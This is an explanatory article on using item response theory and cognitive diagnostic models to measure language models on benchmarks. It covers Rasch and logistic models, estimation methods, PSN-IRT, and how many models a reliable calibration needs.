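# Item response theory and cognitive diagnostic models as measures of language models

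## What do item response models say about a test and its examinees?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for scoring tests. Psychometricians developed it in the middle of the twentieth century, and testing organisations use it to build and score examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination. The models explain a table of right and wrong answers using two kinds of unobserved numbers, an ability for each examinee and a difficulty for each question. Since about 2015 researchers have applied the models to machine-learning systems instead of people, and since about 2024 they have done so widely with language models. A related family, cognitive diagnostic models, uses the same kind of table to describe each examinee by a list of skills instead of a single ability.

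### The response table

The response table has one row for each examinee and one column for each item, which is a single question or task. An examinee here is usually one language model with a fixed version, prompt and settings. Each cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented table for four models and five items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Average |
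|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |

Developers of benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI systems, usually publish only the last column. B and C look identical in that column, although B solved item 3 and C solved item 5. Every model solved item 1, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Only the two weakest models solved item 5, which is odd. The answer key may be wrong, or the item may test something unrelated to the other four.

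The averages also depend on which items are in the test. Without item 1, model A scores 75% and model D scores 25%, so the gap between them grows from 40 points to 50 though neither model has changed. Truong and Koyejo (2025) argue in *AI Measurement Science* that anyone can assign a model a percentage score, but the score measures something only if it corresponds in a principled way to a property of the model.

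Items like item 1 are common. In a pilot for the blog post *From people to machines*, a psychometrician ran recent models on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and BBQ (questions that probe for social bias). Nearly half the items gave no information about the strongest models, because those models all answered correctly or all failed. This was a small spare-time analysis, and the proportion could be quite different on other benchmarks.

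### One to four numbers per item

The simplest item response model is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each examinee one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The probability of a correct answer, P, depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, P is 0.5, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which an examinee has an even chance of answering it correctly. An examinee with θ = 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73, on an item with b = 0, and a chance of 0.27 on an item with b = 2.

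Ability θ and difficulty b are both measured in logits, the unit of log-odds. Under the Rasch model the log-odds of success are θ − b, so one more logit of ability multiplies the odds on every item by about 2.72. That raises an examinee's chance of success from 50% to 73% on one item and from 88% to 95% on an easier one. Equal gains in ability therefore produce smaller percentage-point gains near the top of the scale, where strong models on leaderboards tend to score.

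Truong and Koyejo point out that a language model at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks its most probable next word, often gives the same answer every time. Its chance of answering a particular item correctly is then 0 or 1, but a 73% chance from an item response model can still describe how often it succeeds across many items of that difficulty.

The Rasch model has every item separate strong from weak examinees equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives each item its own discrimination a:

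P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a rises from 1 to 2 on an item with b = 0, the chance of a right answer rises from 0.73 to 0.88 for an examinee at θ = 1 and drops from 0.27 to 0.12 for one at θ = −1. The curve of P against ability is steeper, so a right answer is stronger evidence that the examinee's ability is above the item's difficulty.

Neither formula allows for luck. As ability falls, P goes to zero, but a hopeless examinee who picks at random among four options will still be right a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds a floor c:

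P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With c = 0.25 and the other numbers as before, the chance of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88, or 0.91. The difficulty b is now the ability at which that chance is 62.5%, halfway between the 25% floor and certainty.

When the examinees are machines, c can be very different from the chance of a lucky guess. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016) treated 128 classifiers (programs that sort data points into classes) as examinees and the data points as items. On an artificial data set with three classes, the fitted values of c for four example points ranged from 0.0002 to 0.71, while classifiers that guessed at random succeeded about 36% of the time overall. The researchers concluded that c was unrelated to chance and only gave the curve extra freedom to fit the data.

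At the other end, a strong examinee may slip on an easy item. Barton and Lord proposed an upper limit d for this in 1981, which gives the four-parameter model, or 4PL:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With d = 0.95, the probability in the running example is 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.88 ≈ 0.87, and no examinee, however able, has more than a 95% chance of answering correctly. Analysts seldom use the 4PL, but its upper limit has a natural interpretation for language models. An automatic grader that expects "7" may reject "$7.00", which limits how often even a perfect examinee is marked correct.

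### Three items, two right answers

Suppose a test has three Rasch items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and an examinee gets two of them right. What is the examinee's ability? Try θ = 0. The chances on the three items are then 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, which add up to an expected score of 1.5. The examinee scored 2, so the ability should be higher. At θ = 0.80 the chances are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00. This is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. (Other ways of estimating would pull such a short test towards the group average.)

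Nothing in that calculation used the identity of the missed item. The probability of a whole row of answers shows why. Multiply the three Rasch formulas together and the result is

exp(θS − the summed difficulties of the items answered correctly) / (a product that is the same for every pattern of answers)

where S is the number of right answers. Ability meets the pattern only through S, so two examinees with the same total on the same items must get the same ability. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic. A proof in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, covers the converse: among models in which only θ − b matters, the Rasch curve is the only one for which the raw total is enough. Anyone who treats average accuracy as a full summary of ability is assuming, knowingly or not, something close to the Rasch model.

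The three possible patterns have different probabilities, though. Among examinees with two right answers, the Rasch model predicts that 67% missed the hardest item, 24% the middle one and 9% the easiest, and these shares are the same at every level of ability. A person-fit statistic uses this information, which the total score leaves out, to measure how improbable an examinee's pattern is.

Under the 2PL, it matters which item an examinee misses, because each right answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination. If the three items have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, from easiest to hardest, missing only the hardest leaves a weighted score of 1.5 out of 3.5, while missing only the easiest leaves 3.0. The last column of the table below uses the discriminations in reverse order.

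| Item missed | Rasch | 2PL, discriminations 0.5, 1, 2 | 2PL, discriminations 2, 1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest (b = 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| Middle (b = 0) | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.07 |
| Easiest (b = −1) | 0.80 | 1.91 | −0.92 |

The examinee who missed the easiest item has either the highest of the three abilities or the lowest, depending entirely on the items' discriminations. When everyone has answered the same items, the 2PL gives extra credit for difficult items only so far as they are also the more discriminating ones. The common description of these models as giving extra credit for hard questions needs that qualification. So does the statement in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) that respondents who tend to solve the most difficult items receive high abilities. Under the 3PL, which adds a guessing floor, a right answer to an item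 far above the examinee's level raises the ability estimate little, because a lucky guess explains it well enough.

### What the models assume

These calculations depend on assumptions. In a historical review, Sijtsma and Junker identify local independence and response functions that rise with ability as the two shared by nearly all item response models. The models as given here also assume a single ability and item parameters that hold for every group of examinees.

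An item response model with a single ability assumes that one number per examinee accounts for everything the items have in common. This assumption fails if one language model is strong in mathematics and weak in law and another is the opposite, because no single ordering of the two is right for both kinds of item. Item response models with several abilities avoid this assumption but have more parameters to estimate.

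Local independence means that once ability is fixed, success on one item carries no information about success on another. The probability of an examinee's answers is then the product of the probabilities of each answer, as the three-item example assumed. Five questions about one reading passage violate local independence, since an examinee who misreads the passage is likely to get all five wrong. So does a benchmark that contains the same question several times with trivial changes. An item response model treats each copy as independent evidence, so it overstates the precision of the ability estimate.

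The third assumption is that, on every item, success becomes more likely as ability rises. The 2PL can expose violations because its formula allows a to be negative, and a negative discrimination means that weaker examinees do better on that item. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues tested this on the artificial data set, in which they had deliberately corrupted 20 of the 200 points. The fitted model gave negative discrimination to those 20 points and no others.

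In the same experiment, several imperfect classifiers received higher abilities than an imaginary classifier that was right on every point. The perfect classifier agreed with the corrupted labels on 20 items, as weak classifiers tended to, so the model gave it a lower ability. After the researchers removed the items with negative discrimination, the perfect classifier received the highest ability. On a real data set of heart patients, they could not tell whether such items were errors or just unusual cases, and most benchmark users will be in the same position.

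Invariance, the fourth assumption, means that an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for every group of examinees. If it holds, an analyst can estimate the item parameters from one group's answers, which psychometricians call calibration, and then use them to score other examinees. Examinees who took different items can also be placed on the same scale. In the Rasch model, for example, examinees with abilities 1 and 0 have chances of 0.73 and 0.50 of answering an item with difficulty b = 0 correctly, and 0.27 and 0.12 on an item with b = 2. On both items, the odds for the abler examinee are 2.72 times the odds for the other, because the difficulty cancels out of the ratio. Truong and Koyejo compare this to thermometers, which should give the same temperature whatever liquid is inside them.

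Even with invariance, an analyst has to choose a zero and a unit for the ability scale, usually by setting the calibration group's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average. When the examinees are people, the group can be a sample from a known population, but when they are AI systems, it is whichever models someone chose to run. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo state that their indicators depend on the set of systems and the set of problems, and may change when either does. Psychometricians themselves disagree about whether an ability estimated this way counts as a measurement or only as a ranking.

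### Skills in place of one ability

A teacher who learns that a pupil has an ability of 0.80 in arithmetic still doesn't know whether to teach fractions or subtraction. A cognitive diagnostic model instead gives a skill profile, which marks each skill as mastered or not. Three skills allow eight profiles, from none mastered to all. The analyst must first decide what the skills are and record which ones each item requires in a table called a Q-matrix. Fitting the model then gives the profile that best explains the examinee's answers. Two examinees with the same total score can have quite different profiles. A mistake in the choice of skills or in the Q-matrix affects every profile.

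### From school tests to language models

Statistical methods for placing unobserved quantities on a scale go back at least to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled how people judge which of two things is greater. Replacing item difficulty in the Rasch model with a second competitor's strength gives the model behind rankings based on people's votes between two chatbots' answers. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, dates the theory itself to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh, and credits Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service with leading its development over the next half-century. Rasch published his model in 1960. Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces the 2PL to Lord in 1952, though Lord used a slightly different curve, and the 3PL to Allan Birnbaum in 1968. The theory came into everyday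 use only when computers became cheap in the late 1970s and 1980s.

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) built the first such scale for language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. Each item was a pair of sentences, and the task was to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They used 180 pairs, 90 easier ones on which all five earlier annotators had agreed and 90 harder ones on which four of the five had. About 1,000 paid workers on an online marketplace labelled each set. The researchers then removed every item that fitted its curve badly, depended on another item or barely discriminated, which left 124 pairs. A single ability did not explain the answers, and each of the three labels required a separate one. The harder "follows from" pairs produced no usable model.

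They next gave the surviving items to a neural network of the time. Its accuracy on the easier "follows from" pairs was 96.5%, but its ability of −0.13 put it at the 45th percentile of the human workers. On the harder contradiction pairs, its accuracy was 78.9%, but its ability of 1.78 put it at the 96th percentile. The item parameters explain this reversal, because an average worker had at least an 81% chance of answering each surviving "follows from" item correctly, which made near-perfect accuracy normal. The comparison is a little loose, because the accuracies cover all the pairs of each kind in the original test data while the abilities come only from the surviving items.

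Lalor and colleagues also saw a hint of invariance. On pairs where neither relation holds, the network's accuracy fell from 88% on the easier set to 83% on the harder one, but its estimated ability changed little, from 0.42 to 0.44. They fitted the two sets separately, so the two estimates are comparable only if the two crowds of workers were equally able.

Because human answers cost money, most later work calibrated items on the machines' own answers. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues did this early on with their 128 classifiers. In the 2018 study, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the method to game-playing programs, using Atari games and the games of a general video-game competition as items. They left out the guessing floor, since a program that presses buttons at random should do badly at a video game. They also introduced an indicator called generality, which measures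 whether a program handles nearly all the easy games or has specialised in a few hard ones. In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary regression models to estimate the difficulty of items in areas from classification to automated reasoning.

By 2024 there was enough of this work for a three-hour conference tutorial. *Item Response Theory for Natural Language Processing* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) covered how to use the models to build test sets, choose training examples, rethink leaderboards and evaluate chatbots. It also presented software for fitting much larger tables than older programs could manage. Such software was needed for tables like the two Truong and Koyejo use, one with 172 language models and 217,268 questions and the other with 4,416 models and 21,176 questions. The first has more than a thousand items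 for every model, whereas Lalor and colleagues had about eleven people for every item.

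## How are ability and difficulty estimated from a table of answers?

The three-item example started from known difficulties, so only the ability had to be estimated. In a real response table the difficulties are also unknown, so the analyst has to estimate every ability and every difficulty from the same grid of ones and zeros. Several methods do this, and they differ in what they assume and how long they take.

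### Choosing a zero and a unit

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in a Rasch fit doesn't change any difference θ − b, so the probabilities stay the same and no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. The 2PL also leaves the unit undetermined, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations doesn't change a(θ − b). Its direction is undetermined too, since switching the signs of all a, θ and b gives an equally good fit in which weaker models get higher numbers. The Rasch model fixes the unit and direction only by setting every discrimination to 1.

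To fix the scale's zero point, analysts can make the abilities sum to zero, set one item's difficulty to zero, or assume in advance that the values centre on zero. Truong and Koyejo describe the sum-to-zero rule as the usual one for AI benchmarks. Under that rule, adding ten weak models to the table raises the ability estimates of all the other models, even though those models have not changed.

The usual unit, the standard deviation of the abilities, doesn't determine which end of the scale means higher ability, so analysts often require every discrimination a to be positive, as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does. This rules out the negative discriminations that exposed the corrupted labels in the experiment with 128 classifiers. To detect such labels, an analyst can let a go negative and, if necessary, flip the scale after fitting so that ability rises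 with accuracy.

Estimates from two separate fits therefore can't be compared directly. The Winsteps manual's page *Estimation methods* describes a 2022 comparison by Linacre in which several programs estimated difficulties from the same data, and each set of estimates had its own logit scaling. The usual remedy is to shift and rescale one set so that its mean and standard deviation match the other's, as in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026).

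### Joint maximum likelihood

The most direct method is to find the abilities and difficulties that together make the observed table most probable. The procedure starts with every value at 0. For each examinee, it compares the number of right answers with the number that the current values predict, and raises the ability if the examinee did better than predicted. For each item, it raises the difficulty if fewer examinees solved it than predicted. It then recentres the scale and repeats these steps until the values stop changing.

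Joint maximum likelihood is fast and assumes nothing about how abilities are distributed. But it gives no measure of uncertainty, and its estimates have a bias that adding examinees doesn't remove, because each new examinee adds another unknown ability to estimate.

Two items are enough to show the bias of joint maximum likelihood. Suppose a huge number of people answer two Rasch items whose difficulties are 1 logit apart. People who get both right or both wrong provide no evidence about which item is harder. Among those with exactly one right answer, 73% solved the easier item, whatever their ability, and the log-odds of 73% is 1, the true gap. Joint maximum likelihood gives each of these people an ability halfway between the two estimated difficulties, where the expected score is 1. At that ability, the log-odds of solving the easier item is half the estimated gap. To match the observed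 73%, half the estimated gap must be 1, so the method estimates a gap of 2 logits, twice the true one.

With M items the stretch is roughly M/(M − 1), or about 1% for 100 items. Truong and Koyejo therefore consider the method good enough for benchmarks with more than 100 questions, but their reassurance concerns the difficulties. The Rasch formula treats rows and columns alike, so abilities are stretched in the same way, with the number of models in place of M, and AI tables usually have few models. The gap in ability between two models is doubled, however many items they answer, and with twelve models the stretch is around 9%. This changes the distances between models but not their ranking. According to *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching module, the bias in the item parameters is worst for discrimination.

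When the table has too few rows, one option is to get more information from each cell. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits the 2PL to a model's probabilities as well as to repeated right-or-wrong answers, assuming that both follow the same curve.

An analyst using the Rasch model can avoid the bias by estimating the difficulties without estimating any abilities. As in the three-item example, among examinees with the same total score, the share who missed each item is the same at every level of ability. These shares depend only on the difficulties, so the analyst can estimate the difficulties from them. This method, called conditional maximum likelihood, doesn't work for the 2PL or 3PL, because in those models the total score doesn't contain all the information the answers give about ability.

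### Marginal maximum likelihood

The more general solution treats each ability as a random draw from a distribution, usually a normal one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging over that distribution leaves only the item parameters to estimate. According to *py-irt* (2022), a paper on a software library, Bock and Aitkin published the standard algorithm for this in 1981. It alternates between two steps.

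The first step uses the current difficulties to work out how probable each ability is for each examinee. If only five abilities are possible, the examinee with two right answers on items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1 has a 1% probability of an ability of −2, 13% of −1, 47% of 0, 34% of 1 and 5% of 2. Real programs use a finer grid of abilities. The second step weights each examinee's possible abilities by these probabilities and changes each item's difficulty until its expected number of right answers equals the observed number. The new difficulties change the probabilities, so the algorithm returns to the first step. Each round raises the probability of the observed table or leaves it unchanged.

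A separate calculation then estimates the abilities. The average of the five-point spread is 0.31, compared with 0.80 from maximum likelihood on the same answers. It is lower because the assumed distribution pulls a short test's estimate towards the group average.

The algorithm is very quick on small and medium tables when each examinee has one ability, but the grid grows from 61 points for one ability to 3,721 for two and 226,981 for three. The estimated difficulties approach the true ones only as the number of examinees grows, and they rely on the assumed distribution of abilities being about right. Abilities may well be normally distributed in a random sample of schoolchildren, but there is much less reason to expect this of a dozen hand-picked language models, several of them strong and a few deliberately weak.

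### Perfect scores and priors

A model that answers all three items correctly has no finite maximum likelihood estimate of ability, because a higher ability always fits better. The probability of three right answers is 0.82 at θ = 3 and 0.99 at θ = 6, and it approaches 1 as θ increases. If a model gets every item wrong, the estimate goes to minus infinity. An item's difficulty also has no finite estimate if every model solved it or every model failed it.

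Under the 2PL, the estimate of an item's discrimination, a, can also be infinite. This happens if, for example, the seven strongest of twelve models solve an item and the five weakest fail it, because a steeper curve always fits better. Such clean splits are common with only a dozen models.

A prior is a distribution that the analyst assumes for a parameter before seeing the answers. It prevents infinite estimates by making extreme values less probable. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability for three right answers out of three is 0.93. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 1.89. Because this difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of prior, the estimated ability of a model with a perfect score deserves less trust than the estimates for models ranked near it. The prior matters much less in long tests with mixed results.

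Truong and Koyejo give standard priors for each parameter, with a standard deviation of 1 for abilities, a standard deviation of 1 to 2 for difficulties, and a distribution restricted to positive values for discrimination. With hierarchical priors, the centre and spread are instead estimated from the table. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) uses hierarchical priors to fit a model with five abilities.

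### Sampling and variational inference

The priors and the answers together define a posterior, a probability distribution over all possible sets of parameter values. The 0.93 above is the peak of such a distribution, which gives only a single best value, while Markov chain Monte Carlo covers the whole distribution. The program starts from some set of values and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new values are more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. After a warm-up period, the values it visits are a sample from the posterior, and the spread of the visited values of θ measures the uncertainty about that ability.

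This method assumes only the item response model and the priors, but it is slow. Wu, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Item Response Theory*, timed an efficient version on simulated tables of 100 items. With 1.56 million people, it took 217 hours, while their own method took 800 seconds.

Variational inference replaces the sampling with a search for a simple distribution that approximates the posterior. The analyst typically gives each ability and each difficulty a separate bell curve, then adjusts the centres and widths until the result is as close as possible to the true posterior. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) used this method for language-processing systems. Separate curves can't represent correlated errors in ability and difficulty, which arise because underestimating the items' difficulty also makes a model look weaker.

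Wu and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a row of answers into a bell curve for that examinee's ability. On five large data sets from education and cognitive science, it predicted hidden answers as well as the sampling method did. But it needed around 500 people, and for tables with about 100 they recommended sampling, which is quick enough at that size. They also warned against using the 3PL on small or medium data sets, because estimating the guessing floor takes far more data. Most tables of language models are small by this standard. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated AI benchmarks in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found the fast estimators unreliable when there were few models.

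### How precise is an ability estimate?

An answer is most useful when its outcome is hard to predict. For the 2PL, the information that an item provides about an examinee is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the examinee's chance of success. With a = 1 and P = 0.5, this is 0.25. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred well-matched items give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2 logits, so a 95% interval extends about 0.4 logits either side. Two models measured this well must be about 0.55 logits apart before the difference stands out from chance at the usual 5% level. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

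| Distance between ability and difficulty (logits) | Information per item, a = 1 | Standard error from 100 items, a = 1 | Standard error from 100 items, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 2.73 |

Sharply discriminating items give more information about ability than other items when their difficulty is close to the examinee's ability, and less when it is far away. An easy benchmark can therefore have thousands of items and still measure a strong model imprecisely. Guessing also reduces precision. With a guessing floor of 0.25, an item whose difficulty equals the examinee's ability provides 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25, which raises the standard error for 100 such items from 0.20 to 0.26. Adaptive tests use the same formula to choose each item for the information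 it should give.

These standard errors treat the item parameters as known exactly. When a dozen models' answers supplied the parameters, the real uncertainty is larger.

### PSN-IRT

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the lists of unknown parameters with two neural networks, a method they called PSN-IRT (for Pseudo-Siamese Network). One network takes a code that only identifies a language model and returns the model's ability. The other takes a code that identifies an item and returns its four 4PL parameters: difficulty b, discrimination a, floor c (which they call the guessing rate) and upper limit d (which they call feasibility). The 4PL formula combines the ability and these four parameters into a probability of success, and training adjusts both networks to bring the probabilities closer to the observed answers.

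Training PSN-IRT minimises the negative logarithm of the joint likelihood, so the method is related to joint maximum likelihood. It assumes no distribution of abilities and reports no standard errors. Extreme estimates stay finite because training ends after a fixed number of passes and because the items share one network, whose weights are kept small during training. The codes contain no information about an item's wording, so a new item requires further training. Replacing the codes with numerical summaries of the text made predictions slightly worse.

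The data are the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong at the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four were chosen because they were weak, such as Vicuna-7B. Each item has four parameters and twelve right-or-wrong answers, which makes 167,484 item parameters and 502,452 answers in total. The table gives the average estimates for each benchmark, from hardest to easiest.

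| Benchmark | Content | Items | Difficulty b | Guessing rate c | Feasibility d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | applying theorems | 800 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | short factual questions | 3,000 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 198 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 5,000 | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| MBPP | basic programming | 500 | −0.35 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
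| BBH | mixed reasoning tasks | 6,511 | −0.60 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 164 | −0.64 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 1,319 | −0.79 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 14,042 | −0.84 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a scene continues | 10,042 | −1.04 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| ARC-C | school science | 295 | −1.16 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

To test the estimates, the researchers trained on 60% of the answers, used 20% for tuning and predicted the remaining 20%. PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of these correctly. The 4PL model scored between 70.7% and 72.1%, depending on whether it was fitted by joint maximum likelihood, sampling or one of two kinds of variational inference. Most of the gain came from the networks, since a Rasch version of PSN-IRT reached 79.5%.

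They also split the test answers in two, ranked the models from each half and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical. τ was 1.00 for PSN-IRT, 0.91 to 0.97 for the other 4PL fits, and 1.00 for an ordinary Rasch model fitted by maximum likelihood. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so 0.97 means that the two rankings disagreed on one pair.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues retrained on random subsets of the items, and the new item parameters correlated with the original ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. This is evidence that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate, because both sets came from the same twelve models. Researchers usually test accuracy by generating artificial answers from known parameters and checking whether a new fit recovers them, as in the study of short-answer grading, but Zhou and colleagues didn't do this.

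Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, tried to estimate the missing uncertainty by retraining the published code on 29,309 of the items and fitting a normal distribution around the weights in each network's last layer. Only 2 of the 66 pairs of models differed with at least 95% probability. The models ranged from Vicuna-7B to DeepSeek-V3, and with so many items the standard error of a difference in accuracy is at most about 0.4 percentage points, so it is hard to believe that so few pairs really differ. Most of the estimated uncertainty probably comes from the approximation.

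Zhou and colleagues' main finding about the benchmarks is that they are too easy for strong models. Some models had abilities above 3, while no benchmark's average difficulty reached 0.7. Information was correspondingly low, averaging 0.0004 per item on GSM8K. Over its 1,319 items, the total is about 0.5, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.4 logits, seven times that of 100 well-matched items.

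The direction of this finding is surely right, but its size depends on uncertain item parameters. In Mandujano Reyes's refit, 88% of items had almost no information (below 0.0001) at the strongest model's ability. Averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty reduced that share to 6.5%. The 4PL is also ambiguous when all twelve models fail an item, because very high difficulty and very low feasibility explain the failures equally well. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low feasibility of TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond to vague or flawed questions, but some of those items may have been too hard for the models of the time, in which case the difficulty ceiling is higher than it looks.

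They then asked whether using only the most informative items would bring the ranking of models closer to one based on human votes between chatbots' answers. With the weak models left out, the ranking from all items agreed with the human ranking at τ = 0.24, and the ranking from the 1,000 most informative items agreed at τ = 0.90. This is a large improvement on a very small sample of 21 pairs of models, of which the full set ordered 8 differently from the human ranking and the smaller set ordered 1 differently. Mandujano Reyes found that informative items did no better than random ones, but used the ranking from the full item set as the reference because the old human votes were unavailable.

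The claim about contamination, meaning that models had met test items in training, has the weakest support. Zhou and colleagues infer it from items with unusually high guessing rates (c), such as a multiple-choice question about the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's studies of memory, which has an estimated c of 0.75 and content that is available online. The averages for ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU are close to the 0.25 expected from blind choice among four options, so only the outliers need another explanation. A high c means that even weak models tended to succeed, which also happens when a question is easy or its wrong options are implausible. It can also be a by-product of curve fitting, as it was with the 128 classifiers. Showing contamination would have required evidence about the training data or a comparison between models that had met an item and models that hadn't, and Zhou and colleagues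 had neither.

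## What does a trustworthy calibration need?

Testing organisations usually calibrate a school examination on thousands of pupils, each of whom answers a few dozen items. Datasets for language models instead have few models and many items. Zhou and colleagues had 12 models and 41,871 items, and even a big leaderboard may have only a thousand models for a benchmark of 14,000 items.

Each ability estimate uses one model's answers, so a long benchmark can measure ability precisely if the item parameters are right. An item's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from the models' answers to that item, so their precision depends on the number of models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* confirmed this in simulations with 25 to 1,000 models or items. Errors in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, and errors in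 the abilities shrank with the square root of the number of items. Adding items therefore does little to improve the calibration of existing ones.

The next table gives the standard error, in logits, of a Rasch difficulty estimate when the models' abilities are known and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Number of models | Medium item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
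| 12 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With twelve models, the 95% interval around a medium item's difficulty extends about 1.25 logits on either side, which is more than the distance from an average model to one in the top sixth. In practice the analyst must also estimate the models' abilities, and usually the items' discriminations, so the real errors are larger.

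Some benchmarks have both few tasks and few tested models. CyBench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, has 40 tasks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. If each task has a discrimination of 1, the standard error of each model's ability estimate would be at least 0.32 logits, even if the task parameters were known exactly.

### Abilities in clusters

Precision also depends on where the models' abilities lie. Suppose a table has eight strong models and four weak ones, like that of Zhou and colleagues. The strong models have an ability of 2, the weak ones −2, and an item has a discrimination of 2. If the item's difficulty is 0, there is an 80% chance that all the strong models solve it and all the weak ones fail. The chance is 78% if the difficulty is −0.5 and 66% if it is 0.5. The same column of ones and zeros is the most likely outcome in all three cases, so it gives very little information about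 which difficulty is right. Results from a few models with abilities near 0 would give much more.

Clustered abilities also violate the normal distribution that marginal maximum likelihood usually assumes. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses a version of the 2PL that also allows ability distributions to be skewed, clustered or multi-peaked. This removes a false assumption, but it doesn't make up for the lack of models with middling ability.

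Jiang and colleagues tested how much these problems matter by simulating answers from three common item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks. They then fitted the simulated answers with four estimators from recent benchmark studies: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and the neural method of Zhou and colleagues. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they checked whether each estimator could handle the data at all. They also compared its ranking of the language models, its predictions of their performance and its estimates of the item characteristics with the true values.

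Classical estimators became infeasible on some of the large benchmarks. Scalable estimators could handle them, but gave unreliable rankings and item characteristics when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. An analyst with a dozen models and 40,000 items will therefore struggle to get a reliable calibration, because the estimators fast enough for that many items need more models.

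Their warning covers rankings and item characteristics but not predicted performance. A plausible reason is that predicting a cell requires only the product a(θ − b), and many wrong combinations of discrimination, ability and difficulty give the right product. If so, the neural method's 80% accuracy on held-out answers is weak evidence that its item parameters are correct. The simulation also favored the estimators, because its artificial answers came from item response models. Real answers break the models' assumptions to some degree, so the same estimators will probably do worse on them.

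### Are twelve models enough?

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses 12 models for calibration. The researchers ranked candidate models by overall capability, divided the ranking into roughly equal intervals and picked one model from each, plus a few more from the top and bottom. They fitted the table by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The difficulties changed little when they refitted it with one model left out, so they concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates.

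Their way of choosing models is good because it leaves no gap in the middle of the scale. The check by refitting is weaker than it looks, because any two refits share at least ten models and will give similar estimates even if all of them are far from the truth. Take a Rasch item that 6 of 12 equally able models solve. Its estimated difficulty equals the models' ability, with a standard error of 0.58 logits. If the analyst drops one model, 5 or 6 of the remaining 11 have solved the item, and the estimate moves by only 0.18. The jackknife, a standard technique, converts such movements into a standard error. For 12 models, it multiplies the typical movement by the square root of 11, which gives 0.60, close to the correct 0.58.

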